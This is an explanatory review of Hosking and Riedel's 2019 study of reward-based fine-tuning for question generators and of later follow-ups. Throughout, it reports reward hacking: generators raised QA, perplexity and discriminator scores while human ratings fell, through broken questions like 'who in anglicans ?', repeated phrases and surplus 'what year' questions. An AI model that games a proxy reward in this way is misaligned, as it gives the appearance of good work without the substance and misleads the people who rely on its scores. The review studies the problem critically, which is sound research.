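# Hosking and Riedel's "Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models": when higher rewards made worse questions

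## What did Hosking and Riedel test, and how did they train their models?

In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) took a neural network that writes questions about a passage of text and trained it further to write questions that score higher on automatic measures of quality. The scores went up, but human raters gave the new questions lower marks than those the network had written before the extra training.

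The paper grew out of Tom Hosking's master's project at University College London. The published code, Hosking's *Neural Question Generation*, is headed "MSc Project". Sebastian Riedel supervised the master's dissertation, according to the acknowledgements in Hosking's doctoral thesis, *Learning Weakly Structured Representations for Text-to-Text Generation* (2024). The paper appeared in June 2019 at NAACL, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

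### The task and the data

Question generation is the task of writing a question from a passage and a marked answer within it. In Hosking and Riedel's toy example, the passage is "this paper investigates rewards for question generation", the marked answer is "question generation", and the model should produce something like "what is investigated in the paper?" Researchers wanted such models for uses such as automatic tutoring and generating extra training data for question-answering systems.

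The task is the reverse of question answering. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation* that a question about a passage usually has only one answer, but many questions can fit the same passage and answer. For the answer 1066, their system wrote both "when did the battle of hastings take place?" and "in what year was the battle of hastings fought?" In the toy example, "what does the paper investigate rewards for?" would work at least as well as the question the paper gives.

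No dataset existed specifically for question generation, so researchers used one from question answering. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles, and the answer to each question is a segment of the passage. A question generator can train on the same data, with the passage and answer as input and the question as output. But SQuAD supplies only one question for each passage and answer, called the ground-truth question, so the model never trains on the other questions that would have been just as good.

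### Why rewards looked attractive

The standard way to train a text generator is teacher forcing. The model writes a question one word at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word. During training, the program feeds it the earlier words of the ground-truth question, whatever the model itself would have written, and raises the probability of the correct next word. In the toy example the model receives "what is investigated" and training pushes up the probability of "in". Formally, training minimises

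$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, D, A),$$

where $D$ is the passage, $A$ the answer, $y_t$ the ground-truth word at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the ground-truth words before it, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters.

At test time there is no ground-truth question to feed in, so the model has to continue from its own earlier words, some of them wrong, which it was never trained to do. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this mismatch exposure bias and warn that errors quickly accumulate along the sentence. Hosking and Riedel argue that SQuAD's single question per answer makes this problem worse. Teacher forcing raises the probability of that one question but doesn't specify how to divide the remaining probability between other valid questions and nonsense.

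In theory, training with a reward could avoid both problems. A reward is a number given to a finished output, which training tries to raise. Because the model writes the whole question before it is scored, training acts on the model's own sentences, mistakes included. A valid question can also earn a high reward even if it isn't in the dataset.

The size of this second advantage depends on the reward. Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU, a standard score in machine translation. BLEU counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a human-written reference, takes a geometric mean over the different lengths, and penalises outputs that are too short. BLEU-4, the usual version, counts sequences of one to four words. In question generation, the only reference is the ground-truth question. "What does the paper investigate rewards for?" shares only "what" and "the paper" with the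 toy reference, and no sequence of three words, so its BLEU score is close to zero.

Yuan and colleagues therefore tried rewards that need no reference question. One measured whether a question-answering system could answer the generated question, and the other measured fluency with a language model. Training raised both measures. Whether it made the questions better was a separate matter, and they had not yet checked: the paper says that a human evaluation was under way and reports no results from it. Hosking and Riedel set out to test this assumption that the rewards were good proxies, meaning measurable quantities that can stand in for the quality one cares about. (They knew of another group that had asked people to rate a generator trained on rewards, with promising results, but those rewards still measured similarity to the ground-truth question.)

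There was already some reason to doubt the answerability reward in 2017. After training on it, Yuan and colleagues' generator scored 74.2 out of 100 on this measure, up from 65.3, while questions written by people scored only 70.5 with the same question-answering system. A small 2017 network is unlikely to have written clearer questions than crowdworkers, and Yuan and colleagues suggested that it may have learned to exploit the answering system. They found that one way it did this was to put the question word last, as in "southern california is famous for what?" This brings the question closer to the wording of the source sentence, where the answering system has to find a match.

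### The starting model

Hosking and Riedel rebuilt the architecture of Yuan and colleagues, a recurrent encoder-decoder. One network, the encoder, reads the passage word by word and turns it into lists of numbers, and a second, the decoder, writes the question from them. Another layer encodes the answer, so the decoder starts from a summary of both passage and answer. The model also uses attention, which lets the decoder put more weight on some words of the passage than on others at each step. A copy mechanism lets the decoder take a word straight from the passage, which it needs for names and rare terms missing from its fixed vocabulary.

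They first trained this model with teacher forcing alone. It scored 13.5 BLEU-4 (out of 100) on a test set that Du, Shao and Cardie had used in 2017. Yuan and colleagues had reported 10.2 for the equivalent model, but on a different portion of SQuAD, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the reimplementation was sound and that later training did not start from an unusually weak model.

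Everything after this point is fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, here to raise a reward.

### The three rewards

**The QA reward** measures how well a question-answering system recovers the intended answer from the generated question. The system reads the passage and the question and picks out a span of the passage, $\hat{A}$. The reward is the word overlap between this span and the intended answer $A$, measured by F1:

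$$R_{\text{QA}} = \text{F1}(\hat{A}, A) = \frac{2pr}{p + r},$$

where $p$ is the share of words in $\hat{A}$ that belong to $A$, and $r$ is the share of words in $A$ that appear in $\hat{A}$. Take the toy question again. Given "what is investigated in the paper?", a system might well return "rewards for question generation". Two of those four words belong to the intended answer, and both words of the intended answer are there, so $p = 0.5$, $r = 1$ and the reward is about 0.67.

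F1 measures only the answer the system returns, so a garbled question gets full marks if it leads the system to the right span. Yuan and colleagues foresaw that a model could raise its score by putting the answer in the question, so they blocked the model from copying answer words. They used MPCM as their answering system, while Hosking and Riedel used the newer QANet. According to the notes to Hosking's code, the project's own version of MPCM had not got past 55% F1, which may explain the change.

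**The LM reward** measures how predictable the question is under a separate language model, a network that assigns a probability to each next word given the words before it. The measure is perplexity. For a generated question $\hat{Y}$ of $T$ words, let $q_t$ be the probability that the language model assigns to word number $t$, given the words before it. Then

$$H = \frac{1}{T}\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{q_1} + \dots + \log_2 \frac{1}{q_T}\right), \qquad \text{PPL} = 2^{H}, \qquad R_{\text{LM}} = -\text{PPL}.$$

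The exponent $H$ is the average number of bits of surprise per word. If the language model gave every word of a question a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50 and the reward −50. Ranzato and colleagues describe perplexity, roughly, as the number of words a model is "hesitating" between at each step. The reward has a minus sign because training pushes rewards up, and fluent text should have low perplexity.

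This formula includes neither the passage nor the answer. The LM reward can therefore favour text that resembles the language model's training data, but it doesn't measure whether a question relates to the passage. What the reward favours depends on that training data. Yuan and colleagues trained their language model on more than 80,000 SQuAD questions, so low perplexity meant that a question resembled those in SQuAD. Hosking and Riedel describe theirs as a single-layer recurrent network but don't state what text they trained it on.

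Training a model to improve either the QA reward or the LM reward can worsen the other. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on the QA reward alone, perplexity rose from 175.7 to 300.9. Fine-tuning on the LM reward alone lowered perplexity to 155.6, but the answerability score also dropped, from 65.3 to 61.1. This trade-off is the reason for combining the two rewards in a weighted sum, which both papers tried.

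**The discriminator reward** was Hosking and Riedel's own addition. They trained a classifier, the discriminator, to tell human questions from generated ones, so that they didn't have to decide in advance what makes a question good. For its training data, they used the starting model to generate a question for every passage and answer in the training set, then mixed these with the ground-truth questions. The discriminator is a modified QANet that takes the passage, question and answer together and outputs the estimated probability that the question came from the dataset, which serves as the reward. In principle this reward covers both fluency and relevance, since a failure in either can show that a question was generated.

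They used the discriminator in two ways. In the first, they froze it before fine-tuning began. A frozen discriminator was trained on questions from the starting model, so as fine-tuning changes the generator, the discriminator scores text that is less and less like its training data. Any flaw in the discriminator also goes uncorrected throughout fine-tuning. In the second, which they call adversarial, they alternated updates to the generator and the discriminator, so that the discriminator kept learning from the generator's latest output. As in generative adversarial networks, the two networks train against each other. The drawback is that the reward keeps changing, so a question that earned 0.8 early in fine-tuning may earn much less later.

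### One training step

These rewards share a technical difficulty. Neural network training usually calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. But a question is made of discrete words, which can't be changed by small amounts, so this calculation can't run backwards from the reward through the words to the generator. Hosking and Riedel used REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. These methods need only the value of the reward, and they make outputs with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

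For each passage and answer, a fine-tuning step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a question $\hat{Y}$ by beam search, a procedure that keeps several of the most probable partial questions at each word, extends them all, and finally returns a probable complete one.
2. The question-answering system, the language model or the discriminator (or some combination) scores the question, which gives a reward $R(\hat{Y})$.
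3. The program subtracts the running mean of recent rewards, $\mu_R$, and divides by their running standard deviation, $\sigma_R$.
4. It feeds the generated question back through the decoder by teacher forcing, as if this were the ground truth, to recover the internal values from which it can compute the gradient of the question's log-probability.
5. It multiplies this gradient by the normalised reward and updates the parameters, while the ordinary training loss on the ground-truth question continues to apply.

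The REINFORCE formula behind steps 3 to 5 is

$$\nabla L_{\text{RL}} \approx -\frac{R(\hat{Y}) - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, D, A),$$

where $\pi$, the policy, is the generator's probability distribution over next words, and training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. (Yuan and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but their definition of the loss as negative expected reward requires it.)

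The formula comes from a short calculation. The goal is to raise the expected reward, $\sum_Y \pi(Y) R(Y)$, taken over all possible questions. Only $\pi$ depends on the generator's parameters, and $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, so

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_Y R(Y)\, \nabla \pi(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(Y)\, \nabla \log \pi(Y)\big].$$

The reward is now just a multiplier, and one can estimate the right-hand side by generating questions and scoring them. Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible questions always sum to one, but it reduces the noise in the estimate when it centres the multipliers on zero. Yuan and colleagues found that normalising the reward in this way stabilised training.

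For example, suppose the QA reward has a running mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A question with a reward of 0.8 gets a weight of (0.8 − 0.4)/0.2 = +2, and the update makes the model more likely to write it again. A question with a reward of 0.2 gets a weight of −1, so the update makes it less likely, but with half the strength. In the scheme of Yuan and colleagues, a ground-truth question has a weight of 1, so the first question would influence the update twice as strongly as a human-written one. The formula doesn't account for how a question earned its reward, so a clear question and a string of words that happens to lead the answering system to the right span both get +2 if their reward is 0.8.

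The procedure departs from the textbook version in two ways. First, the derivation assumes that the program draws questions at random from the model's distribution, whereas beam search returns one to which the model already assigns a high probability. Yuan and colleagues adopted beam search because rewards failed to improve without it, but it probably narrows the range of questions generated during training. Second, the running mean pools rewards across passages, so the procedure compares each question's reward with the recent average rather than with the rewards of other questions about the same passage. A mediocre question about an easy passage can therefore get a positive weight.

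Yuan and colleagues kept the ordinary loss in step 5 to stop fine-tuning from overwriting what the model had learned earlier, and Hosking and Riedel did the same. If the model drifts towards strange but well-rewarded questions, it gives the ground-truth questions a lower probability, which raises this loss. How much this restrains the model depends on how the loss is weighted against the reward, which the 2019 paper doesn't report.

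Hosking and Riedel fine-tuned six versions of the model in this way, using the LM reward alone, the QA reward alone, both together, the frozen discriminator, the adversarial discriminator, and the QA and LM rewards combined with the adversarial discriminator. They computed all the automatic scores for each version and sent human raters questions from two of them, the one trained with the QA and LM rewards and the one that also used the adversarial discriminator.

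## Did higher rewards produce better questions?

Fine-tuning did raise the rewards. Hosking and Riedel give each automatic score as a change from the starting model:

| Reward used in fine-tuning | QA score | Perplexity | Discriminator score | BLEU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | +3.9 | +226 | +5.4 | −4.5 | +1.7 |
| LM | −3.7 | −13.4 | +1.5 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| QA and LM | +2.0 | −16.3 | +2.9 | −2.6 | −0.5 |
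| Frozen discriminator | −2.1 | −9.4 | +2.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Adversarial discriminator | −2.5 | −1.0 | +10.8 | −2.7 | +6.4 |
| QA, LM and adversarial discriminator | +1.3 | −6.2 | +10.0 | −2.4 | +1.0 |

The QA score is F1 from 0 to 100. The discriminator score is the percentage of generated questions that the discriminator classed as human-written. The last column is the teacher-forcing loss on the ground-truth questions in the test set. Lower is better for perplexity and this loss, so a minus sign for either means an improvement.

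Each of the six models improved on every reward used to train it, but its other scores often got worse. Training on the QA reward alone raised perplexity by 226, and training on the LM reward alone lowered the QA score by 3.7. Yuan and colleagues had found the same trade-off. Training on both rewards improved both scores, and perplexity fell further than with the LM reward alone. Hosking and Riedel report that the LM score did not rise smoothly when it was the only target. They suspect that the QA reward acted as regularisation, a constraint that stabilises training.

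BLEU fell in every case. The starting model scored 13.5, and the QA model scored about a third lower. Hosking and Riedel attribute the drop to training that aims less directly at the ground-truth questions. The drop alone doesn't show that the questions got worse, because BLEU also penalises valid questions that use different words. To find out, the researchers needed people to read the questions.

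### The human ratings

Three workers rated 300 generated questions from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), once for the fluency of the language and once for relevance to the passage and answer. The average ratings were:

| Model | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| QA and LM rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| QA, LM and adversarial discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Ground-truth questions | 4.67 | 4.72 |

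Both fine-tuned models got lower ratings than the starting model for fluency and relevance. The LM reward was meant to approximate fluency, and the QA reward was meant to approximate relevance. In the model trained on these two rewards, perplexity improved by 16.3 but rated fluency fell by 0.29, and the QA score rose by 2.0 but rated relevance fell by 0.37. The model that also used the discriminator had better perplexity and a better QA score too, but its ratings fell by 0.45 for fluency and 0.30 for relevance.

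The starting model was well below human quality, by 1.33 points in fluency and 1.60 in relevance. Fine-tuning on the QA and LM rewards widened both gaps by just over a fifth.

The ratings went down, which the small size of the F1 gain doesn't explain. A gain of two points may be too small to produce an improvement that people would notice, but in that case the ratings should have stayed flat.

For the model with QA and LM rewards, the teacher-forcing loss improved slightly, but people rated the questions lower. This can happen because the loss measures only how well the model predicts human-written questions, not the quality of the questions it writes on its own. Of the five automatic measures, only BLEU moved in the same direction as the ratings for this model. This is very weak evidence that BLEU tracks quality, because BLEU fell in all six runs and people rated only two of the resulting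 models.

### How a bad question earns a high reward

Hosking and Riedel illustrate the problem with a passage about the United Methodist Church. It traces the church's beliefs to the writings of its founders, whom it lists in three groups with labels in brackets: John Wesley and Charles Wesley (Anglicans), Philip William Otterbein and Martin Boehm (United Brethren), and Jacob Albright (Evangelical Association). The marked answer is "john wesley and charles wesley". The ground-truth question is "who were two of the founders of the united methodist church?", and the starting model wrote "which two methodist can be traced to the church 's founders ?"

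The model trained on the QA reward alone wrote "who in anglicans ?"

This question is broken English but works well as a set of search terms. "Who" restricts the answer to people, and "anglicans" occurs once in the passage, immediately after the marked answer. A question-answering system that looks for a person's name near "anglicans" will find the Wesleys, and F1 only compares the words it returns with the marked answer. The human-written ground-truth question identifies the answer less precisely, because Otterbein and Boehm were also founders. A system that returned their names would have given a reasonable answer, but it would share only the word "and" with the marked answer, so the human question would receive a reward close to zero.

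Even "who" alone can earn a reward. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) tested a rule that always returns the first person named in the passage. On SQuAD, the rule's F1 score was about a third of a trained model's. In the Methodist passage, it returns "john wesley". Both words are in the answer and, counting each match once, they cover two of its five words, so $p = 1$, $r = 0.4$ and the reward is about 0.57.

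Other researchers had already found this weakness in question-answering systems by deleting words from human questions. In *How much should you ask?*, Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) took 800 SQuAD examples and, wherever the system had answered correctly, removed the least influential words one at a time for as long as the answer stayed right. Their standard was lenient, since an answer counted as right if it contained at least one word of the true answer. One word of the question was enough in 32% of cases. The shortest sufficient questions consisted mostly of question words and nouns, which is also the pattern of "who in anglicans ?" The researchers attribute the result partly to SQuAD's passages, which are short and stick to one topic, so one keyword often leaves only one candidate answer.

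In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) ran a stricter version in which the system had to keep returning exactly the same span. They still cut SQuAD questions to an average of 2.3 words. When they shortened "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the system's confidence in its answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People did much worse on the shortened questions, with their F1 score falling from 80.6 to 31.7 on 200 examples. The QA reward would have been the same for the full and shortened questions, since the system's answer didn't change.

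Both teams tested an older system than QANet, which Hosking and Riedel used for their reward, so the numbers don't directly apply to QANet. But the weakness appears in more than one system. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (2020), SQuAD questions again shrank from more than eleven tokens (words or pieces of words) to between two and three. Those researchers searched for short questions by deleting tokens, whereas in Hosking and Riedel's 2019 experiment, fine-tuning led the generator to similar questions without anyone looking for them.

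The model trained on the LM reward alone failed in another way. It repeated the phrase "according to the writings of the church 's founders" over and over. This isn't a question, but the repetition raises the LM reward because the second copy of a phrase is much easier to predict than the first.

Suppose the first copy of a phrase takes an average of 6 bits per word under the language model, for a perplexity of $2^6 = 64$, and each further copy takes only 1 bit per word because the phrase is already in the context. With two copies the average is 3.5 bits and the perplexity is about 11. With four copies the average is 2.25 bits and the perplexity is below 5. Each repetition raises the reward but adds nothing for the reader.

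The numbers in this example are invented, but later measurements show the same effect. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) fed repeated sentences to a language model and measured each word's probability. A single repetition raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, and further copies raised it more, even when the sentence was a string of random words. The effect was stronger for sentences that were likely to begin with, so stock phrases are more likely to start a loop. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) took well-written Wikipedia sentences and repeated the last ten tokens of each one three times. Average perplexity fell from 412 to 14, and it fell for every sentence. Larger language models still have this problem. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) measured perplexity with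 Llama 3.1 8B, a far more capable model than any available in 2019, and found that incoherent, repetitive text could still score well.

Wang and colleagues also found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, whatever their quality. This makes the most dramatic result from 2019, the QA model's perplexity rise of 226, harder to interpret. Hosking and Riedel call the rise catastrophic and treat it as confirmation that the model had learned to exploit the answering system. Broken grammar probably explains much of the rise, but if many of the model's questions were as short as "who in anglicans ?", some of it would come from length alone. Average perplexity is also sensitive to extreme values, so a minority of very strange questions could account for much of the increase.

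When both rewards applied, the model wrote "who are the writings of the church 's founders ?" This has the form of a question and is made of ordinary English phrases, so a language model should find it fairly predictable. It also begins with "who" and ends with the words that come just before the Wesleys' names in the passage, which may well be enough for the answering system to find them. But it makes no sense, because writings are not people. Each reward seems to have ruled out the other's crudest failure, since the loop gives the answering system nothing to look for and "who in anglicans ?" is bad English, but the two together still allowed a question that is wrong in a less obvious way.

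### Why the correlations did not help

The rewards were somewhat related to quality. Across all rated questions, the QA score correlated with human relevance ratings at 0.439, and the LM score with fluency ratings at 0.355. If these are ordinary linear correlations, squaring them shows that the scores account for about 19% and 13% of the variation in the ratings. Hosking and Riedel pooled questions from different sources to calculate the correlations. If the pool included the ground-truth questions, which people rated far higher than the rest, the correlations among one model's own questions may be weaker.

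They also found that a low QA or LM score was a good sign that people would give a question the lowest rating, but among the better questions, the scores didn't separate the mediocre from the good. They wrote that a good question will probably get high scores, but a question with high scores isn't necessarily good.

Suppose a model can write 100 questions about some passages, and 20 of them are good. Of the good ones, 18 get a high score, and so do 24 of the 80 bad ones. Then only 18 of the 42 high-scoring questions (43%) are good, even though 90% of the good questions score highly. Training uses only the score, so it reinforces the 24 bad questions as strongly as the 18 good ones. If the bad ones are easier to produce, for instance because "who" plus a nearby noun works on many passages, the model can end up writing more of them than before.

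The same asymmetry had appeared in other text generation tasks. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, compared 21 automatic metrics with human ratings of generated sentences about restaurants and hotels. The word-based metrics had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with the ratings for sentences that people had rated as uninformative, but the correlations barely reached 0.2 for average and good sentences. Unlike the QA and LM rewards in the 2019 paper, most of these metrics compared the output with a human reference, so the asymmetry is not specific to those two rewards.

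### How strong is the evidence?

Human raters saw the output of only two fine-tuned models, both trained on a combination of rewards. They did not rate the QA-only model that wrote "who in anglicans ?" or the LM-only model that produced the loop. The evidence that these two models exploited their rewards therefore comes from one passage and the automatic metrics. It is convincing evidence that such exploits occurred, but it doesn't establish how common they were. Most of the LM-only model's output was probably not looping, since its BLEU score fell only 1.9 points from 13.5 and endless loops share few word sequences with real questions.

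Hosking and Riedel call the model trained with QA and LM rewards "significantly worse" than the starting model, but they report no statistical test or confidence interval for the ratings, and no measure of how well the three workers agreed. They also don't say how the 300 questions were divided among the models, or whether every worker rated every question.

How the questions were divided among the models affects how clear these drops are. If a question's average rating has a standard deviation of 1 point across questions, then with 100 questions per model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models would be about ±0.28. The fluency drop of 0.29 would barely exceed this margin, and the relevance drop of 0.37 would exceed it more comfortably. With 300 questions per model, the margin would be about ±0.16, and both drops would clearly exceed it. This rough calculation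 ignores differences between raters, which would widen the margins.

Such omissions were common at the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reviews 41 papers with human ratings from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. The number of ratings per item was missing for 34% of the experiments. Its simulations indicate that a typical design, with three workers and 100 items, often has too small a chance of detecting a real difference (low statistical power). *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, reaches the same conclusion about small differences between models.

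I would therefore put more weight on the absence of improvement than on the exact size of the decline.

In all four comparisons, the score was lower than the starting model's. If the rewards had been good proxies for question quality, at least some scores should have risen. But the four comparisons are not independent, because they share a baseline and the same workers.

The paper's claim about the discriminator is harder to reconcile with its numbers. Hosking and Riedel write that the outputs of the adversarially trained model "do not appear to be significantly worse". Yet the rated model that used the adversarial discriminator lost 0.45 points in fluency, more than the 0.29 lost by the model they call significantly worse. They may have been relying on their own reading of the outputs, or referring to the model trained on the discriminator alone, which nobody rated. The paper reports no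 significance test, so readers can't check the claim.

Hosking and Riedel also explain this failure differently. Their abstract attributes the poor results to a model that "simply learns to exploit the weaknesses of the reward source", but they conclude that the discriminator never learned a useful enough distinction between human and generated questions, so fine-tuning on it just added noise. This claim is narrower, because noise would make the questions worse even if the model had not found any particular flaw to exploit.

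The share of questions that passed as human rose by about 10 percentage points in both adversarial runs. Pure noise doesn't fit these automatic scores very well, and the rise suggests that the generator was following some consistent signal. Hosking and Riedel don't specify which version of the discriminator produced the scores, so another possibility is that the discriminator got worse as it kept training.

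The QA-only model's discriminator score rose by 5.4 points, more than twice the 2.5-point gain of the model trained to raise the frozen discriminator's score. Questions in the style of "who in anglicans ?" are unlikely to look more human than the starting model's questions. But the discriminator had learned to recognise generated questions from the starting model's output, so it may have rated the QA-only model's questions as human because they contained different mistakes. If so, the discriminator did have a weakness that a generator could exploit, although the paper gives no example of a model doing so.

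## Have later experiments on question generation agreed?

Later experiments have mostly agreed. They also produced models that earned higher rewards while people rated their questions lower. But a few rewards improved the ratings, so the 2019 result doesn't extend to every reward.

The favourable human evaluation that Hosking and Riedel already knew about came from Kumar, Ramakrishnan and Li's *Putting the Horse Before the Cart* (2018). They fine-tuned a generator on SQuAD with four rewards for similarity to the ground-truth question: three overlap scores (BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE-L) and a trained measure of similarity in meaning. The 2019 revision also tests two more rewards, always together. One counts the short word sequences that the question shares with the source sentence. The other, much like Hosking and Riedel's QA reward, measures whether a question-answering system returns the intended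 answer.

Three judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on the grammar, meaning and relevance of questions about 100 sentences. Of the four similarity rewards used alone, only ROUGE-L beat AutoQG, the group's earlier system, on relevance. The model trained on BLEU alone scored 14.5 BLEU-4, against 12.7 for AutoQG, but the judges found only 41.5% of its questions relevant, against 48% for AutoQG. Adding the other two rewards raised relevance by 14 to 37 percentage points, depending on the similarity reward.

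Kumar and colleagues never tested the QA reward alone, so its apparent success may have depended on the source-overlap reward, which could have blocked its worst exploit. "Who in anglicans ?" shares no two-word sequence with the Methodist passage, so it would earn nothing for overlap if the measure counts pairs of words. But the nonsensical "who are the writings of the church 's founders ?" copies seven words in a row and would score well. The judges also never rated the group's own model without reward training, so the comparison with AutoQG can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of changes to the network.

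### Three rewards, tested one at a time

*Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2020) is the closest follow-up. They used HotpotQA, a dataset of about 100,000 questions that require combining several pieces of information, and trained separate models on rewards for fluency, relevance and answerability. The fluency reward was negative perplexity, as in Hosking and Riedel's 2019 paper. The relevance reward came from a classifier that estimates whether a question fits the document.

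The answerability reward differs from the 2019 QA reward in an important way. The generator received no marked answer, so the reward could only measure how confident a question-answering system was in whatever answer it found. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero, it is

$$R_{\text{ans}} = -\log(1 - c), \qquad c = \max_{i \le j} \sqrt{P_{\text{start}}(i)\, P_{\text{end}}(j)},$$

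where $P_{\text{start}}(i)$ and $P_{\text{end}}(j)$ are the probabilities that the answer starts at word $i$ and ends at word $j$. Training subtracted a fixed baseline of $\log 2$, which is the reward at $c = 0.5$. A question with $c = 0.9$ therefore gets a weight of about 1.6, and one with $c = 0.99$ gets 3.9. This pushes the generator hard towards questions about which the answering system is nearly certain.

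Six workers rated questions about 200 documents without knowing which model had written them, with three workers per question. Their average ratings, alongside BLEU, were:

| Reward used in fine-tuning | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) | Unreadable | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 | 11.8% | 13.46 |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 | 10.7% | 15.22 |
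| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 | 4.4% | 14.83 |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 11.0% | 13.95 |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 | 10.0% | 15.41 |

Every model improved on the reward used to train it, but the model trained on answerability wrote far fewer questions that people considered answerable. The model trained on all three rewards had the best BLEU score but the second-worst answerability. Unlike in Hosking and Riedel's 2019 experiments, BLEU rose in every run, partly because the starting model's questions were 1.44 times as long as the ground-truth questions and fine-tuning shortened them.

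The relevance reward improved all three ratings. Raters judged answerability only for readable questions, and this model wrote many fewer unreadable ones, so its small gain in answerability understates the improvement. If unreadable questions count as failures, the share of answerable questions rose from roughly 59% to 67%. Xie and colleagues report no significance test for the human ratings. With 200 questions per model, the drop in answerability from 0.67 to 0.46 is much too large to be noise, but the rise from 0.67 to 0.70 alone could easily be chance.

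The model trained for answerability exploited its reward in a new way, by asking more "what year" questions. These made up 45.0% of its output, compared with 11.2% of the starting model's. HotpotQA contains many questions about dates, and Xie and colleagues think the answering system had learned to treat such questions as easy to answer. In one of their examples, the model trained on all three rewards got a high answerability reward for "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" The question makes no sense, but the passage is about a book published in 1922, so the answering system has an obvious year to return.

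The fluency reward had a different flaw, which was that it relied on perplexity, and perplexity penalises rare names as well as poor fluency. Two generated questions both repeated a name after the question mark, but the one about Dan Smith got a high reward and the one about the film director Kenji Mizoguchi got a low one.

### Why the relevance reward may have worked

The relevance classifier resembles Hosking and Riedel's 2019 discriminator. Both learned from ground-truth questions as positive examples, but their negative examples differed. Hosking and Riedel used questions generated by their starting model, so their discriminator could learn to detect patterns in that model's output, such as a phrase it often used, whether or not those patterns made the questions worse.

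Xie and colleagues instead used human questions that didn't match the document as negative examples. They made three for each ground-truth question: a question about a different document, a copy with one name replaced by a name absent from the document, and a copy with one name replaced by another from the same document. The last kind is often absurd, as in "William Shakespeare is written by the book". Because people wrote most of the words in the negative examples too, the classifier can learn little from style and has to compare the question with the document. The swapped names also imitate a common fault of question generators at the time, which was to ask about things the document never mentions. Fine-tuning on this reward made that fault rarer.

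This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The classifier was also built on BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, whereas the 2019 discriminator was a modified QANet. A later attempt to use nearly the same reward on SQuAD failed.

### Are answerability rewards the best or the worst?

That attempt was part of a comparison of nine rewards by Zhu and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating BERT-based Rewards for Question Generation with Reinforcement Learning*. They conclude that answerability rewards are the most effective, which seems to contradict the 2020 result. People did judge this: three computer science students rated questions about 100 passages without knowing which model had written them. These are the ratings for the starting model and three of the nine fine-tuned ones:

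| Reward used in fine-tuning | Syntax (1–3) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 2.32 | 0.67 |
| Probability of the intended answer | 2.50 | 2.39 | 0.72 |
| Confidence in any answer | 2.41 | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| Relevance to the passage | 2.39 | 2.19 | 0.61 |

Most of the conflict disappears once the two answerability rewards are separated. "Confidence in any answer" is the reward that Xie and colleagues had used (without the logarithm), and it lowered all three ratings here too. The successful reward is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, where the loss is the answering system's error on the intended answer. Writing out the loss gives

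$$e^{-\text{loss}} = P_{\text{start}}(A_s)\, P_{\text{end}}(A_e),$$

where $A_s$ and $A_e$ are the first and last words of the intended answer. Suppose the intended answer is an author's name, but the model asks for a year and the answering system is 95% confident about 1922. The first kind of reward is then about 0.95, and the second is close to zero.

The 2021 result still conflicts somewhat with the 2019 experiment, where the QA reward also depended on the intended answer. But the 2021 improvement was small. An increase from 0.67 to 0.72 means about five more answerable questions in 100, Zhu and Hauff report no significance test, and the best of nine models is likely to have scored well partly by luck. The model's average score on its own reward also hardly changed, from 65.60 to 65.48, so it is doubtful that the reward caused the improvement. The reward had a weight of 0.2 in the loss,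 compared with 0.8 for ordinary training, which may have been too low for the model to learn to exploit the reward.

The other results support Hosking and Riedel. All nine rewards raised BLEU-4, but five lowered syntax, relevance and answerability. Only one reward, the probability of the intended answer, raised all three.

These results also help to assess Xie and colleagues' advice to check how well a reward correlates with human ratings before training on it. In their own data, the relevance reward correlated best with the ratings and was the one that helped. In Zhu and Hauff's 2021 data, the relevance reward correlated negatively with all three ratings, at −0.08 to −0.12, so the check would correctly have ruled it out. But the reward with the highest correlation, 0.11, was confidence in any answer, and it made the questions worse. In Hosking and Riedel's 2019 data, the QA reward's correlation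 with rated relevance was 0.439, far higher than any Zhu and Hauff measured, yet relevance fell.

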